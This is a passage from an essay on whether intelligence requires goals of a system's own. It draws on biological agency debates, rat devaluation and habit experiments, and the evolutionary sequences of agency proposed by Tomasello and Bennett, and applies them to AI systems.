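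A better defence is that a goal's history does not matter. The cell's present organisation makes sugar good for it, and would even if a chemist had just assembled the cell. Jaeger has to accept something like this, because he thinks a biological laboratory might one day create general intelligence. On this view, a goal can be a system's own even if someone designed the system, provided the system now keeps itself going. This answers Dennett, but it also means that a system can have goals of its own without having freely chosen them.

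Jaeger and colleagues describe a kind of choice. A cell may meet food and poison in the same place and have to prioritize either getting the food or avoiding the poison. Its response changes its situation, and so changes which goals it can pursue next. They add that none of this requires awareness, and that in simple organisms the response is largely inherited. Software agents also choose among intermediate goals. The remaining difference is that the cell has a primary goal of staying alive, which it never selected.

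Other biologists doubt that explaining organisms requires a special notion of agency. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne reject the claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the goal-directed activity of organisms. They call it theoretically unsound and find no empirical evidence for it. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, objects that they chose a broad target, though he agrees that such bold claims would need strong proof. DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism is compatible with the fact that cells make themselves, but it weakens the idea that ordinary mechanisms therefore cannot explain cells and so no engineer could build anything like them.

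### Whether the origin of a goal affects how well a system pursues it

Suppose two codebreakers are working on the same message. One volunteered because she loves puzzles, and the other is a conscript who would rather be at home. They try the same ideas in the same order and decipher the message at the same moment. The volunteer has a goal of her own and the conscript has one that an officer gave him, but it would be odd to call her work more intelligent than his.

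A biologist could answer that the conscript stays at his desk because he has other goals of his own, such as avoiding punishment. Jaeger and colleagues argue that all motivation ultimately comes from being fragile and mortal. They write that if a system cannot perish or at least suffer damage, "it has no reason to act".

Precariousness may well explain why organisms act at all, but it does not explain why they act intelligently. Moths and human codebreakers are both mortal, yet they differ greatly in intelligence. A program continues with its task once somebody has started it, whether or not it has a reason to in the biologists' sense. Precariousness would matter more if it affected which problems a system could solve, for example if systems with nothing to lose tended to overlook warning signs or give up on long projects. Experiments could test whether it does.

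Engineers have begun to build systems that could help test this argument. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) proposes that an artificial agent should have a body, take part in conversation and face consequences that threaten its existence. By its classification, personal assistants with lasting memory only take part in conversation, while robots that regulate their own internal state have a body and face such consequences but lack language. It counts some existing systems as having all three features. The designer still decides what the agent must do to survive, so Jaeger could call even its survival an assigned goal. But researchers could give the same agent the same problems with and without a threat to its existence. If it solved them only under threat, that would be evidence that precariousness contributes to intelligence.

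### Jaeger's forecasts and the systems of 2026

Jaeger wrote in 2023 that algorithms could not compete with people on tasks that require common sense or a new frame of reference, or that involve ill-defined problems. He saw no realistic prospect of this changing soon.

Test results had already cast doubt on the forecast about common sense. Barandiaran and Almendros report that by 2023 researchers had declared the well-known Winograd schema challenge obsolete. In that test, a model must work out which person or thing a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not give the answer. Models had also passed two tests that researchers designed to be especially hard for them. But Jaeger asks for "situated" common sense, meaning good judgement in a real setting, and success on short written questions is only partial evidence of that. Barandiaran and Almendros also warn that high average scores can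 hide "pockets of unpredictable failure".

Work on long tasks is better evidence. Barandiaran and Almendros expected errors to accumulate without supervision, so that a system with 98 percent accuracy might put eggshells in a cake mixture and then put the mixture in the fridge. Yet agents in 2026 often finish day-long software tasks. These tasks are rarely well defined at the start. For example, a customer may report only that a page is slow, and the agent has to find out why. Jaeger also expected algorithms to affect the world only through people. An agent that edits files and runs programs no longer needs a person to carry out each step, though people built the tools it uses.

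Mathematics is a less direct test, since Jaeger had already granted that algorithms do well at long proofs. But he had also written that algorithms involve no creativity and cannot create new representations, and long calculation alone seems unlikely to explain all of AI's recent solutions to famous problems.

Some of his other claims sound like forecasts but are conceptual. He writes that a language model will never set its own goals because people programmed it, by definition, to do a specific task. If a model began a research project that nobody had asked for, he could trace the project back to its training and call the goal external. He also holds that an algorithm's world contains nothing hidden. A poker program cannot see its opponent's cards, but he could reply that only the program's data belong to its world. Finally, he remarks that a purely formal system contains no double meanings.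 Chatbots can explain jokes, but that doesn't refute him if he means that the jokes have no meaning for the chatbot.

The dispute over the word "agent" is also conceptual. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and hold that AI systems increasingly exercise some degree of it. Jaeger reserves the word for things that act on their own behalf. All three could agree about everything a system did when it booked a train and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Nothing the system does can refute Jaeger's claim that it has no goals of its own, so the claim also does not predict what the system will be unable to do.

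## Animal experiments that separate goals from habits

Whether a goal is a system's own may be partly a matter of definition, but experiments can test whether an animal represents a goal at all. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects a pellet and wants one. Or past rewards may have linked the sight of the lever so firmly to pressing that the rat now presses without thinking of the pellet. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing a goal-directed action and the second a habit. This use of "goal-directed" is stricter than the one that covers thermostats, because it requires the goal to be represented.

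As long as nothing changes, a rat pursuing a goal and a rat acting from habit both press the lever and eat. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change either the value of the food or the effect of pressing the lever.

### Making the food unattractive

Outcome devaluation changes the value of the food, in three stages.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive. One way is to let the rat eat them until it is full. Another is to inject it with lithium chloride, which causes sickness, so that the rat comes to refuse the pellets.
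3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing now delivers nothing.

The last stage works only because no food arrives. If pellets still came, the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without them, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. A rat that presses less for this reason must have learned what pressing produces.

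Any rat presses less once the food stops, and a recently sick rat may be less active in general, so the experimenter also needs a comparison group. In the usual design, which Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, other rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days, so they do not connect the two.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used a different comparison, in which hungry rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and received a second type regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then used sickness to make the experimental group dislike the food the lever had produced and the control group dislike the free food. In both experiments,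 the experimental group pressed less than the control group when tested without food. Sickness alone could not explain the difference, because both groups had been made sick. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

This was a problem for the old theory that a reward simply strengthens whatever the animal did just before it. All the strengthening happened before the rats fell ill, so on that theory the two groups should have pressed equally.

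*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes another version, which uses two actions. An animal presses a lever for pellets and pulls a chain for sugar solution, and then fills up on one of the two. If it represents what each action produces, it should now prefer the action that leads to the other food, whereas an animal that was merely sleepy would do less of both.

### Breaking the link between action and food

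A rat could pass a simple devaluation test without knowing what pressing the lever does. It might avoid the lever only because the lever reminds it of the food that made it sick. Contingency degradation tests whether the rat knows the effect of pressing. After training, the experimenter begins delivering pellets whether or not the rat presses. The pellets are as good as before, but pressing no longer makes any difference, so a rat that keeps track of the effect of its presses will press less.

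Psychologists measure the difference that an action makes as

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

where each P is the probability of a reward in a given period. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people to press keys for coins. Pressing in any one second paid out with a probability of 0.6 and waiting never did, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, waiting paid out with a probability of 0.9, which made ΔP −0.3. Over a block of 120 seconds, someone who pressed every second could expect about 72 rewards, and someone who did nothing could expect about 108.

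In the most extreme version, called an omission schedule, the action cancels the reward. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because food had always followed it. The experimenter then arranged for any peck to cancel the food. The pigeon went on pecking, got nothing and gradually stopped. Then food followed the signal again, which made the pigeon start pecking again. It went through this full cycle twice in 40 trials. The pigeon had learned that the signal meant food, but apparently not that its own pecking kept the food away.

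### Belief and desire

In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson used this kind of evidence to set two requirements for calling an animal's action intentional. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls them the belief criterion and the desire criterion. An animal meets the belief criterion if it shows that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion if it shows that it wants the outcome. Contingency degradation tests for the belief, and devaluation tests for the desire. Both tests are necessary because a behaviour can pass one and fail the other, as Hurley explains in *Making sense of animals*.

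| Behaviour in rats | Declines when the food loses its value? | Declines when it stops producing food? |
|---|---|---|
| Going to the place where food arrives | Yes | No |
| Pressing a lever after moderate training | Yes, once the rat has tasted the food again | Yes |
| Pressing a lever from habit | No | No |

By these criteria, only lever pressing after moderate training is intentional. "Intentional" here means that a belief and a desire together produce the action, which is less than an intention in Bratman's sense. The tests also don't establish whether the goal is the rat's own. A rat's hunger is its own, but a rat could also pass by working for something its trainer had taught it to value.

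Oddly, after sugar has made rats sick, they immediately go less often to where it arrives but keep pressing for it as before until they have tasted it again. They seem to need to taste it to find out that they no longer like it. An experimenter who skipped the tasting would wrongly conclude that the pressing was a habit. Heyes and Dickinson mention a similar trap. Making rats thirsty instead of hungry changes how they work for sugar solution only if they have drunk it while thirsty before.

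Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has beliefs and desires, and that the criteria neglect the animal's evolution and natural way of life. Heyes and Dickinson accept the point about single experiments, but answer that evolution makes animals behave sensibly in their normal surroundings whatever is going on inside them. Even sunflowers turn toward the sun as if they wanted to. Only an unusual situation, in which the normal response stops working, can reveal whether the individual is reasoning about what it does.

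Unusual situations can also hide abilities. Hurley suggests that a monkey might see that A outranks B and B outranks C, and infer that A outranks C, yet be unable to make the same kind of inference about which tree has the most fruit. Such an animal would have reasons for what it does, but only in some contexts, which Hurley calls "islands of practical rationality". An experimenter who tested it only with fruit would miss its ability to reason about rank.

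### How practice produces habits

In 1982 Adams reported that long training can make rats insensitive to devaluation. As Smith and Graybiel (2014) explain in *Investigating habits*, rats with moderate training pressed a lever less after the food it delivered had become associated with sickness, but rats that had kept training long after learning the task went on pressing. These rats would refuse the food if offered it, so they know to avoid it, but this knowledge does not affect their pressing.

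Brain damage can separate goal-directed action from habit. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports that rats with damage to one part of the frontal cortex, the prelimbic area, did not adjust their behaviour to the value of the food, even after little training. Disabling the neighbouring infralimbic area makes habitual behaviour sensitive to the outcome again. Habits are probably not just weak or careless goal-directed actions, because damaging or disabling different areas removes one and spares the other.

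Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice. Bouton writes that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when the lever is always available. But when his group rewarded rats only during a 30-second tone, pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses. About half of those tones passed without any reward. When every tone brought at least one reward, the rats did form a habit, even though they had the same total number of rewarded presses as rats that got food in only half of the tones. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop paying attention to an action once its result becomes predictable.

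A change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can also make a habitual action goal-directed again, so the animal must have retained its knowledge of what pressing produces throughout the long training.

Some automatic actions are not habits in this sense. Delamater's *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* describes rats that practised a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days until it became automatic. Both groups were still sensitive to the value of the reward on an overall measure of the sequence. Acting quickly and smoothly is therefore poor evidence that an animal has no goal.

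### The search for habits in people

The effect of long training has been surprisingly hard to reproduce in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues taught volunteers to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments with a very similar task and found that people adjusted to the change in value however long they had trained. Two later teams, led by Pool and Gera, also found no effect of the amount of training.

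Pool's and Gera's teams noticed, however, that most of their participants had hardly changed their pressing. They concluded that the task creates habits within one day, so further training can add little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned during the test, so they could save it for later, or they could press because they were bored. The new study therefore replaced food with money. Participants pressed keys to collect gold bars and diamonds, which both added to their pay. After one or three days of training, they saw a message saying that gold would now reduce their pay.

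Of the 107 participants, 71 clearly pressed less for the item that now cost them money, and most of the other 36 adjusted at least slightly. Longer training did not make people less responsive. Of the 55 people who had trained for one day, 31 clearly pressed less, as did 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days. The people who pressed most persistently for the devalued item also tended to rate it as less unpleasant, so some of them had probably misunderstood the announcement.

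Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the data from the two earlier teams. People whose liking for the snack had fallen least also tended to change their pressing least, but the correlations were weak (0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's), so ineffective devaluation is unlikely to explain every case of persistence. Losing money is also a stronger reason to stop than being full, and it may have led some people to override a habit they had. But if the task produced habits, three days of practice should have strengthened them, and the study found no sign of that.

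Experiments that changed what the action does, instead of what the reward is worth, gave a similar result. In the first of three experiments by Molinero and colleagues, 50 students practised one response for 24 blocks and another for 6. When waiting became the better policy, they slowed both responses from about 0.9 per second to less than 0.4, and the extra practice made no detectable difference. It had no detectable effect in the other two experiments either.

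People probably do form habits but can usually override them when they have time to think. In experiments that force them to respond very quickly, they give the practised response even when it is wrong, but they choose correctly when they have longer. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a model in which a decision is a race between possible actions. Habit gives the usual action a head start, and the person's current goals determine how fast each action gains ground after that, so the usual action often wins when time is short.

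These studies make a negative result on a devaluation test harder to interpret than a positive one. Continued responding indicates a habit only if the individual has stopped wanting the outcome, and an average fall in liking across a group does not establish that for each member. A positive result is not conclusive either, because a rat that had often practised with the lever both when hungry and when full could have learned to press in one state and not in the other, without representing the food at all. The change in value therefore has to be new to the animal. The same precautions apply when researchers use such tests to compare species or to look for goals in AI systems.

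### What a habit loses, and whether it is intelligent

An animal's success can look the same whether or not it represents a goal. Smith and Graybiel describe a maze shaped like a plus sign, in which a rat starts from the south arm and finds food by turning right into the east arm. One rat may have learned where the food is, and another may have learned only to turn right. Both succeed every time, so runs from the south can't tell them apart. If they start from the north arm instead, the rat that learned the location turns left and finds the food, while the other turns right into the empty west arm.

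Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, describe what a habit lacks in mathematical terms. They start from a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the habit system stores a single number, *Q*, for how well an action has paid in the past. If we leave out rewards that come later, each new reward *r* changes it by the rule

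new *Q* = *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

where α is the learning rate. The goal-directed system instead works out the value of the action when it needs it, from the probability of each outcome and what that outcome is worth now.

Suppose half of all presses produce a pellet worth 20 units to a hungry rat. After long training, *Q* settles near 10, and the goal-directed calculation also gives 0.5 × 20 = 10. Then sickness lowers a pellet's value to −4. The goal-directed value immediately drops to 0.5 × −4 = −2, which is worse than doing nothing. *Q* is still 10, because it records how rewarding pressing has been but not that the reward was a pellet. *Q* falls when the rat presses without getting any food, but with a learning rate of 0.1 it takes seven presses to drop below 5.

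The habit system's advantage is speed. Keramati and colleagues' model replaces the single number with a range of possible values and a probability for each, which lets the animal estimate what it would gain by deliberating. The animal should deliberate only if this expected gain is greater than the reward it could have earned in the meantime. If it normally earns 2 units a second and deliberating takes 3 seconds, the expected gain must be more than 6 units. Practice makes the stored values more certain, so the animal has less to gain from deliberating. When two actions are about equally good, deliberating remains worthwhile even after long training, which fits experiments in which animals given such a choice stay sensitive to the outcome.

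A learned habit can therefore be a sensible way to act in a stable world, but it looks much less intelligent when the world changes. Zhang and colleagues describe a driver who takes the usual turn despite knowing that construction has blocked the road. We would not call the driver unintelligent for having the habit, which works well on other days and leaves attention free for the traffic. The driver's mistake is failing to use what they already know. *Hierarchical Action Control* proposes that goals and habits may also work together. The driver may choose to go to work because of a goal and make most of the turns from habit.

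The experiments therefore give some support to the claim that one kind of intelligence, the ability to adjust at once to new information about an outcome, requires represented goals. A system that stores only how much reward its actions have brought has to relearn from experience. The experiments do not show that every intelligent performance needs a represented goal and, like Legg and Hutter's measure, they do not favour an animal's own goals over assigned ones.

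Habits also count against the claim that whatever a system does without a goal is imitation. A rat that presses a lever out of habit learned to do so from the results of its own presses, not by copying another animal. It presses without the goal of getting a pellet, but it still gets food as long as the lever works.

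## When goals and intentions appeared in evolution

Experiments can show that a rat represents a goal, but not whether intelligence existed before any animal represented goals. Researchers can study the order in which abilities evolved by comparing living species. If animals solved problems flexibly before any had intentions, then at least some intelligence does not require intention. Whether those early problem-solvers were intelligent depends partly on how intelligence is defined.

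Discussing her book *Bacteria to AI* (2025) with Damiani (2025) for *When We Became Posthuman*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles said that consciousness builds on a much older capacity for nonconscious cognition, which lets people sit in a chair or lift a fork without thinking about it. Her main point was that something can be cognitive without being conscious. Her claim that cognition came before consciousness leaves open whether it also came before intention, since someone who lifts a fork without thinking about it still intends to eat.

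Dornhaus notes in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* that biologists generally use "intention" to mean evolved goal-seeking, which they expect to find in any organism. If they are right, no animal has ever solved a problem without intention in this sense. The argument therefore needs a stricter definition, and some idea of when animals first met it.

### Two accounts of the order

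Natural selection cannot prepare an animal for everything that might happen to it. Tomasello argues in *The Evolution of Agency* that selection instead produced some organisms that work as feedback control systems. They pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and check whether their actions are working.

Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist, distinguishes four kinds of agency among the ancestors of humans. According to Penguin Random House's description of his book, goal-directed agency came first, in ancient vertebrates, followed by intentional agency in ancient mammals, rational agency in ancient great apes, and socially normative agency in ancient humans. Each step brought more complex planning, decision-making and control of behaviour. Humans also came to experience some standards as holding for everyone.

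The independent researcher Max Bennett offers a more detailed sequence. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (Bennett, 2021) presents thirteen hypotheses about when particular abilities appeared in the 600 million years from the first animals with a left and a right side to modern humans. A companion paper, *Five Breakthroughs* (Bennett, 2021), distinguishes two ways of learning from rewards. The first is trial and error, in which an animal stores how much reward each action brings in each situation. The second is planning, in which an animal imagines possible actions and chooses the sequence with the best result. Bennett thinks this kind of trial-and-error learning appeared in early vertebrates and planning in early mammals.

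| Ancestors | Tomasello | Bennett |
|---|---|---|
| Early vertebrates | Goal-directed agency | Trial-and-error learning from rewards; maps of places |
| Early mammals | Intentional agency | Weighing imagined options |
| Early primates (for Tomasello, great apes) | Rational agency | Preparing for needs not yet felt |

Fish can reach a familiar place from a new starting point, which looks like planning. Bennett explains how a fish might do this without imagining the journey. It could learn, for each place, which place to head for next, and swim toward it. If a current pushed it off course, it would turn toward the same place again. Bennett also warns that an animal can pass an outcome devaluation test without planning.

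Bennett's fish is a good candidate for flexible problem-solving without intention, since it finds new routes but never weighs one imagined option against another. It does have a represented goal, because its brain encodes the place it is heading for and uses that to choose its movements.

### How Bennett dates an ability

Behaviour leaves few fossils, so Bennett infers past behaviour from living species. Before claiming that an ability appeared among the early members of a group, he looks for three kinds of evidence. For example, he uses this method to argue that early vertebrates had maps of their surroundings.

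- The in-group condition asks whether varied species within the group, especially those whose ancestors branched off early, have the ability and use corresponding brain structures for it. Fish that have explored a maze without any reward can take the correct path at the first attempt once they have seen a goal. Damage to the part of a goldfish's brain that corresponds to the mammalian hippocampus stops it from learning places, but it can still learn cues.
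- The out-group condition asks whether animals outside the group lack the ability, or evolved it separately. Researchers trained ants to use one path to a food source and another path home. When they moved a homebound ant onto the outward path, it got lost, although turning round would have taken it back to the nest.
- The stem-group condition asks whether the ability would have helped the group's earliest members. Early vertebrates may have lived among large predators in shallow water with many landmarks, where knowing the way to safety would have been useful.

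Similar anatomy in two species doesn't prove that they inherited it from a common ancestor. Birds and bats both fly with modified front legs, but their last common ancestor had no wings. If it had, nearly every other line of land vertebrates would have had to lose them. Bennett prefers the explanation that needs the fewest evolutionary changes, which here is that wings evolved twice.

The stem-group condition is the easiest to satisfy, because one can think of a use for almost any ability. The argument therefore depends mostly on comparisons between species, which are possible only if someone has tested the right animals.

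### Rats that pause at junctions

Rats and mice in a maze sometimes stop at a junction and turn their heads back and forth between the paths. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, because the animal seems to try out the options without taking them. It happens mostly when the choice is hard, for example when the paths lead to similar rewards, after the experimenter has changed the rewards, or early in learning. Once a simple rule such as "always turn left here" works, the pausing stops.

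Head-turning alone might just be hesitation. Brain recordings give better evidence that rats consider where each path leads. The hippocampus contains cells that fire when the rat is in particular places. While the rat stands at the junction, these cells fire in the order they would if it ran down one path, and then in the order for the other. Cells in the ventral striatum that respond when the rat receives a reward also signal the value of the reward at the end of each path while the rat is still deciding. The rat therefore seems to represent both the route and the outcome before it moves.

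Rats also seem to think about options they have already turned down. In one experiment, they could take a poor meal quickly or wait for a better one. Rats that took the worse option tended to look back at the place they had skipped. If they then found out that waiting would have been better, they usually waited longer the next time.

Psychologists have seen this pausing in monkeys and humans as well as rodents, which suggests that early mammals already did it. Bennett suggests it might have helped them choose a route, since they were probably small insect-eaters living in trees, where an animal that chose the wrong branch could not easily go back. But there is almost no evidence on whether other vertebrates, such as lizards, also pause to compare routes. Bennett knew of no published attempt to find out, so they may do it too, and he calls the hypothesis tentative for that reason.

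A rat that compares two routes and chooses the left one has not yet formed an intention in Bratman's sense, because it has not committed itself to a longer plan. The closest ability in Bennett's sequence is preparing for a need that one does not yet feel, as people do when they buy a week's food without being hungry. Bennett knew of only one study that had tested this in non-primate mammals. Squirrel monkeys in that study took their future thirst into account when they were not thirsty, while rats did not. Chimpanzees have also planned a whole day's foraging route at the start of the day. Bennett therefore places the origin of this ability in early primates, long after the first mammals.

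### Birds, cephalopods and insects

All these dates are for the lineage that led to humans. Bennett dates some abilities to early mammals without claiming that only mammals have them, and several of the abilities he discusses seem to have evolved more than once.

Researchers test an animal's memory for particular events by asking it an unexpected question about its own past. In one study, rats learned to earn a reward with one response if they had recently come across food and a different response if they had not. The experimenters then gave them this test at random moments while they foraged, and the rats answered correctly. With the hippocampus temporarily shut down, the rats could still answer when they expected the test but not when it was unexpected.

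Pigeons and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, have also answered unexpected questions. Cephalopods have no equivalent of the neocortex, which mammals need for this kind of memory, so Bennett concludes that they evolved the ability independently. He thinks birds did too, because their brains changed so much after their ancestors separated from those of mammals. Birds have shown some signs of planning foraging routes and preparing for future needs.

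Insects are harder to classify. In one test, a bee learned to push a cap in the middle of a plate to get food. The experimenters then moved that cap to the edge and put the food under a cap of a different shape in the middle. The bee went to the old cap, as if it had learned what the cap looked like but not where the food was. Some researchers have reported that bees use mental maps, while others think bees only track the distance and direction they have travelled.

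Dornhaus interprets the evidence more generously, listing maps, tool use and planning among the skills that researchers have reported in arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. The evidence for planning includes a 1997 study in which jumping spiders distinguished detours that led to prey from detours that did not. Bennett could accept the evidence about insects without changing his sequence, because he thinks the insect brain structures responsible for these skills evolved separately. But if the evidence is right, mammals would not be the only animals to have developed planning, and perhaps not the first.

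Dornhaus also compares two kinds of bee. Some solitary bees in the southwestern United States feed on a single species of cactus and inherit the ability to recognise and handle its flowers. A young bumblebee has to learn what a flower is, but it can learn to get food from any type of flower, and even from tunnels and mazes that scientists build. Learning takes time and leads to mistakes, so it is worthwhile only if the best way to feed varies from one generation to the next but is still predictable enough to learn. Both bees seek nectar and pollen, so that goal cannot explain why the bumblebee is more flexible.

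### Worms, bacteria and slime moulds

Goal-directed behaviour is much older than vertebrates. The tiny worm *C. elegans* normally avoids copper, but it will cross a copper barrier if the food on the other side smells strong enough. A smell that attracts a hungry worm often has no effect on a well-fed one. Bennett uses such worms as models of the earliest animals with brains. Bacteria, which have no nerve cells, also steer toward food.

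Some biologists think that intelligence is just as old. In Scientific American's *New Clues about the Origins of Biological Intelligence*, Rafael Yuste and Michael Levin define it as a purposeful response to available information, often one that anticipates the future. They find it in single cells, tissues and even networks of molecules. By this definition, intelligence is far older than planning, but it cannot be older than purpose, because a response must be purposeful to count as intelligent.

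In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Hayles counts an organism's behaviour as cognitive if the organism senses, interprets, responds flexibly, anticipates and learns. These criteria do not mention purpose. Slime moulds have no brains, but they sense their surroundings, exchange chemical signals and change their shape to suit the situation. According to *Episode 649* of the unSILOED Podcast, Hayles holds that plants and bacteria meet all five criteria.

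Hayles's own examples support a weaker conclusion. In one experiment, biologists gave *E. coli* bacteria the sugar lactose and then another sugar, maltose. After several generations, the bacteria began to switch on their genes for using maltose as soon as they detected lactose. When maltose no longer followed, later generations lost the response. Hayles accepts that this is a genetic adaptation and not fully cognitive, though she thinks the boundary is less clear than people assumed. The evidence on plants is disputed. A team led by Monica Gagliano reported that pea seedlings learned to grow toward a fan that had previously accompanied light. Another researcher could not reproduce the result, and Gagliano's team replied that the second experiment had used different lighting.

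Hayles also judges language models to be cognitive, although she says they lack emotions, desires and preferences. This is close to the conclusion of the evolutionary argument, but she reaches it by applying her five criteria to the models, not from the order in which abilities evolved. She avoids the word "intelligence", which she considers too vague.

The philosopher Fred Adams thinks cognition requires internal states with conceptual content, which would rule out bacteria as early examples of intelligence. Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, replies that states can be about something to different degrees, from a bacterium's states, which concern the conditions it has to seek or avoid to stay alive, to people's use of concepts to think about things that are not present. If Sims is right, bacteria may be cognitive, but they also have something like a goal, because what their states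 are about depends on what they need.

*Not What a Lion Ought to Be* raises a more radical objection, that life can be described purely in terms of causes. On this view, a bacterium's movement is something that happens under certain conditions, not something the bacterium tries to do and could fail at. That would remove goals from early life, but it would also remove problem-solving, because reaching food solves a problem only if some outcome counts as success. Anyone who says that the first organisms solved problems already credits them with a minimal goal. The evolutionary argument can therefore show that intelligence is older than planning or intention, but hardly that it is older than every kind of goal.

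### Whether agency and intelligence evolved together

Chai and Railton think that intelligence could not have emerged unless agency evolved with it. They describe agency in terms of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing one's surroundings, one's own state and the available actions
- having goals
- estimating how good the results of each action would be
- choosing among actions
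- planning and monitoring a series of actions
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this without outside control

A sponge larva ranks low on this scale. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it can swim toward light, dodge immediate threats and find a place on a reef to settle. Even this simple agency helps it survive, so natural selection could build on it.

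In Chai and Railton's account, feedback connects agency with intelligence. An animal that acts on an expectation also tests it, because the result may be different. Correcting its expectations makes the animal better at solving problems, which lets it act in more varied ways and learn more. They see the same process in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and played better as its developers removed human input.

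Comparisons between animals give this account some support. Sea anemones mostly wait for food to come to them. Bennett reports that nearly all attempts to teach anemones and their relatives to associate one event with another had failed, whereas even flatworms, which go after their food, can learn such associations. In 2023, however, researchers reported associative learning in a sea anemone, so an animal that mostly waits for food can apparently learn them too.

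Even if agency and intelligence always evolved together, one might be possible without the other. Some orchids evolved together with the moths that pollinate them, but a gardener can pollinate an orchid with a brush. Similarly, animals may have gotten feedback by acting, while a machine could get it from a person or an automatic check. AlphaZero fits Chai and Railton's account better than this alternative, because it learned from the results of its own moves. But its developers gave it the goal of winning, so this example supports a link between intelligence and pursuing goals, but not between intelligence and having goals of one's own.

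Chai and Railton acknowledge that people still set most goals for AI systems. They point out that animals also change their ultimate goals, and argue that an agent with more fixed responses is less able to adapt when circumstances change. This suggests that flexible goals have some advantage, but a system that pursues one assigned goal in many inventive ways can still be intelligent.

### What the order of events can establish

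Bennett's fish, which finds a new route without intending anything, shows that some flexible problem-solving does not require intention, but other kinds may depend on it. Similarly, insects flew long before any animal had feathers, though a sparrow needs feathers to fly. The fish could not write a novel or carry out a ten-year research project, which people manage partly by committing themselves to plans.

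The order of events is even less informative about whether intelligence requires simple goals, which appeared first. Digestion is also older than planning, and every intelligent animal digests food, but few people would conclude that intelligence requires digestion. To find out whether goals matter, researchers would have to compare animals that have them with similar animals that do not. Evolution provides hardly any such comparisons, because an animal that did nothing to get food, avoid danger or reproduce would leave no descendants. Intelligence evolved independently in birds and cephalopods, but these animals pursue goals too.

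Machines may not need what animals needed. In *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, Hayles (2019) calls it "biologism" to assume that computers must be autonomous to be cognitive because organisms are. The basic goal of organisms is to survive and reproduce, and Hayles argues that design and purpose take the place of that goal in computers. She adds that engineers could build such machines only because humans had already evolved the ability to use symbols. AI's history therefore includes creatures with goals, even if the machines never had to struggle to survive.

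Evolution and AI training also improve designs differently. *The Resource Frame* notes that an organism that fails contributes nothing to later generations, whereas in AI training even a failed intermediate state provides information about how to improve. Developers can also copy a useful design from one system to another, while evolution cannot copy wings from birds to bats. Engineers may therefore not need to follow the route that natural selection had to take. This is a reason not to assume that machines need the goals animals had, but only work on the machines themselves can establish whether they do.

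Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that people who want to make AI more human-like could learn from the series of increasingly complex agents in the evolutionary line that led to humans. He adds that humans later formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language. His suggestion may help anyone who wants a machine to cooperate as people do, but making AI more human-like would not necessarily make it more intelligent.

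### Competence without comprehension

Dennett argued that natural selection produces competence without comprehension, meaning that organisms do clever things for good reasons that neither they nor anyone else had in mind. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* gives the example of a moth whose wing markings deceive predators. The moth benefits from the deception without knowing about it.

Dornhaus gives the example of reed warblers, whose nests cuckoos lay their eggs in. A warbler can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own even though the differences are extremely subtle, but if the egg hatches, the warbler accepts a chick that looks nothing like its own. This is probably because warblers detect the eggs so well that they rarely have to deal with a chick, so there has been little selection for recognising one. A bird that understood what was wrong with the egg would presumably reject the chick as well.

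People who think intelligence requires more than competence can cite the warbler, whose skill fails as soon as the problem changes form. But the warbler lacks an understanding of how the egg and the chick are connected, rather than a goal. It already works hard to raise young, and trying harder would only make it feed the cuckoo more.

Many experts think that language models only give the impression of intelligence. Goodall's *Is AI intelligent?* describes their view with Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", which counts against the models' intelligence only if intelligence requires comprehension. One can test for comprehension as Turing's oral examiner would, by presenting a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form, and a model that fails this test resembles the warbler.

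Dennett's point also bears on the claim that anything produced without intention is imitation. Natural selection has no intentions, yet it produced the first eye, which had no earlier eye to copy and was a real eye because it detected light. A process without intentions can therefore produce something new and effective, although natural selection took an enormous number of generations to do so.

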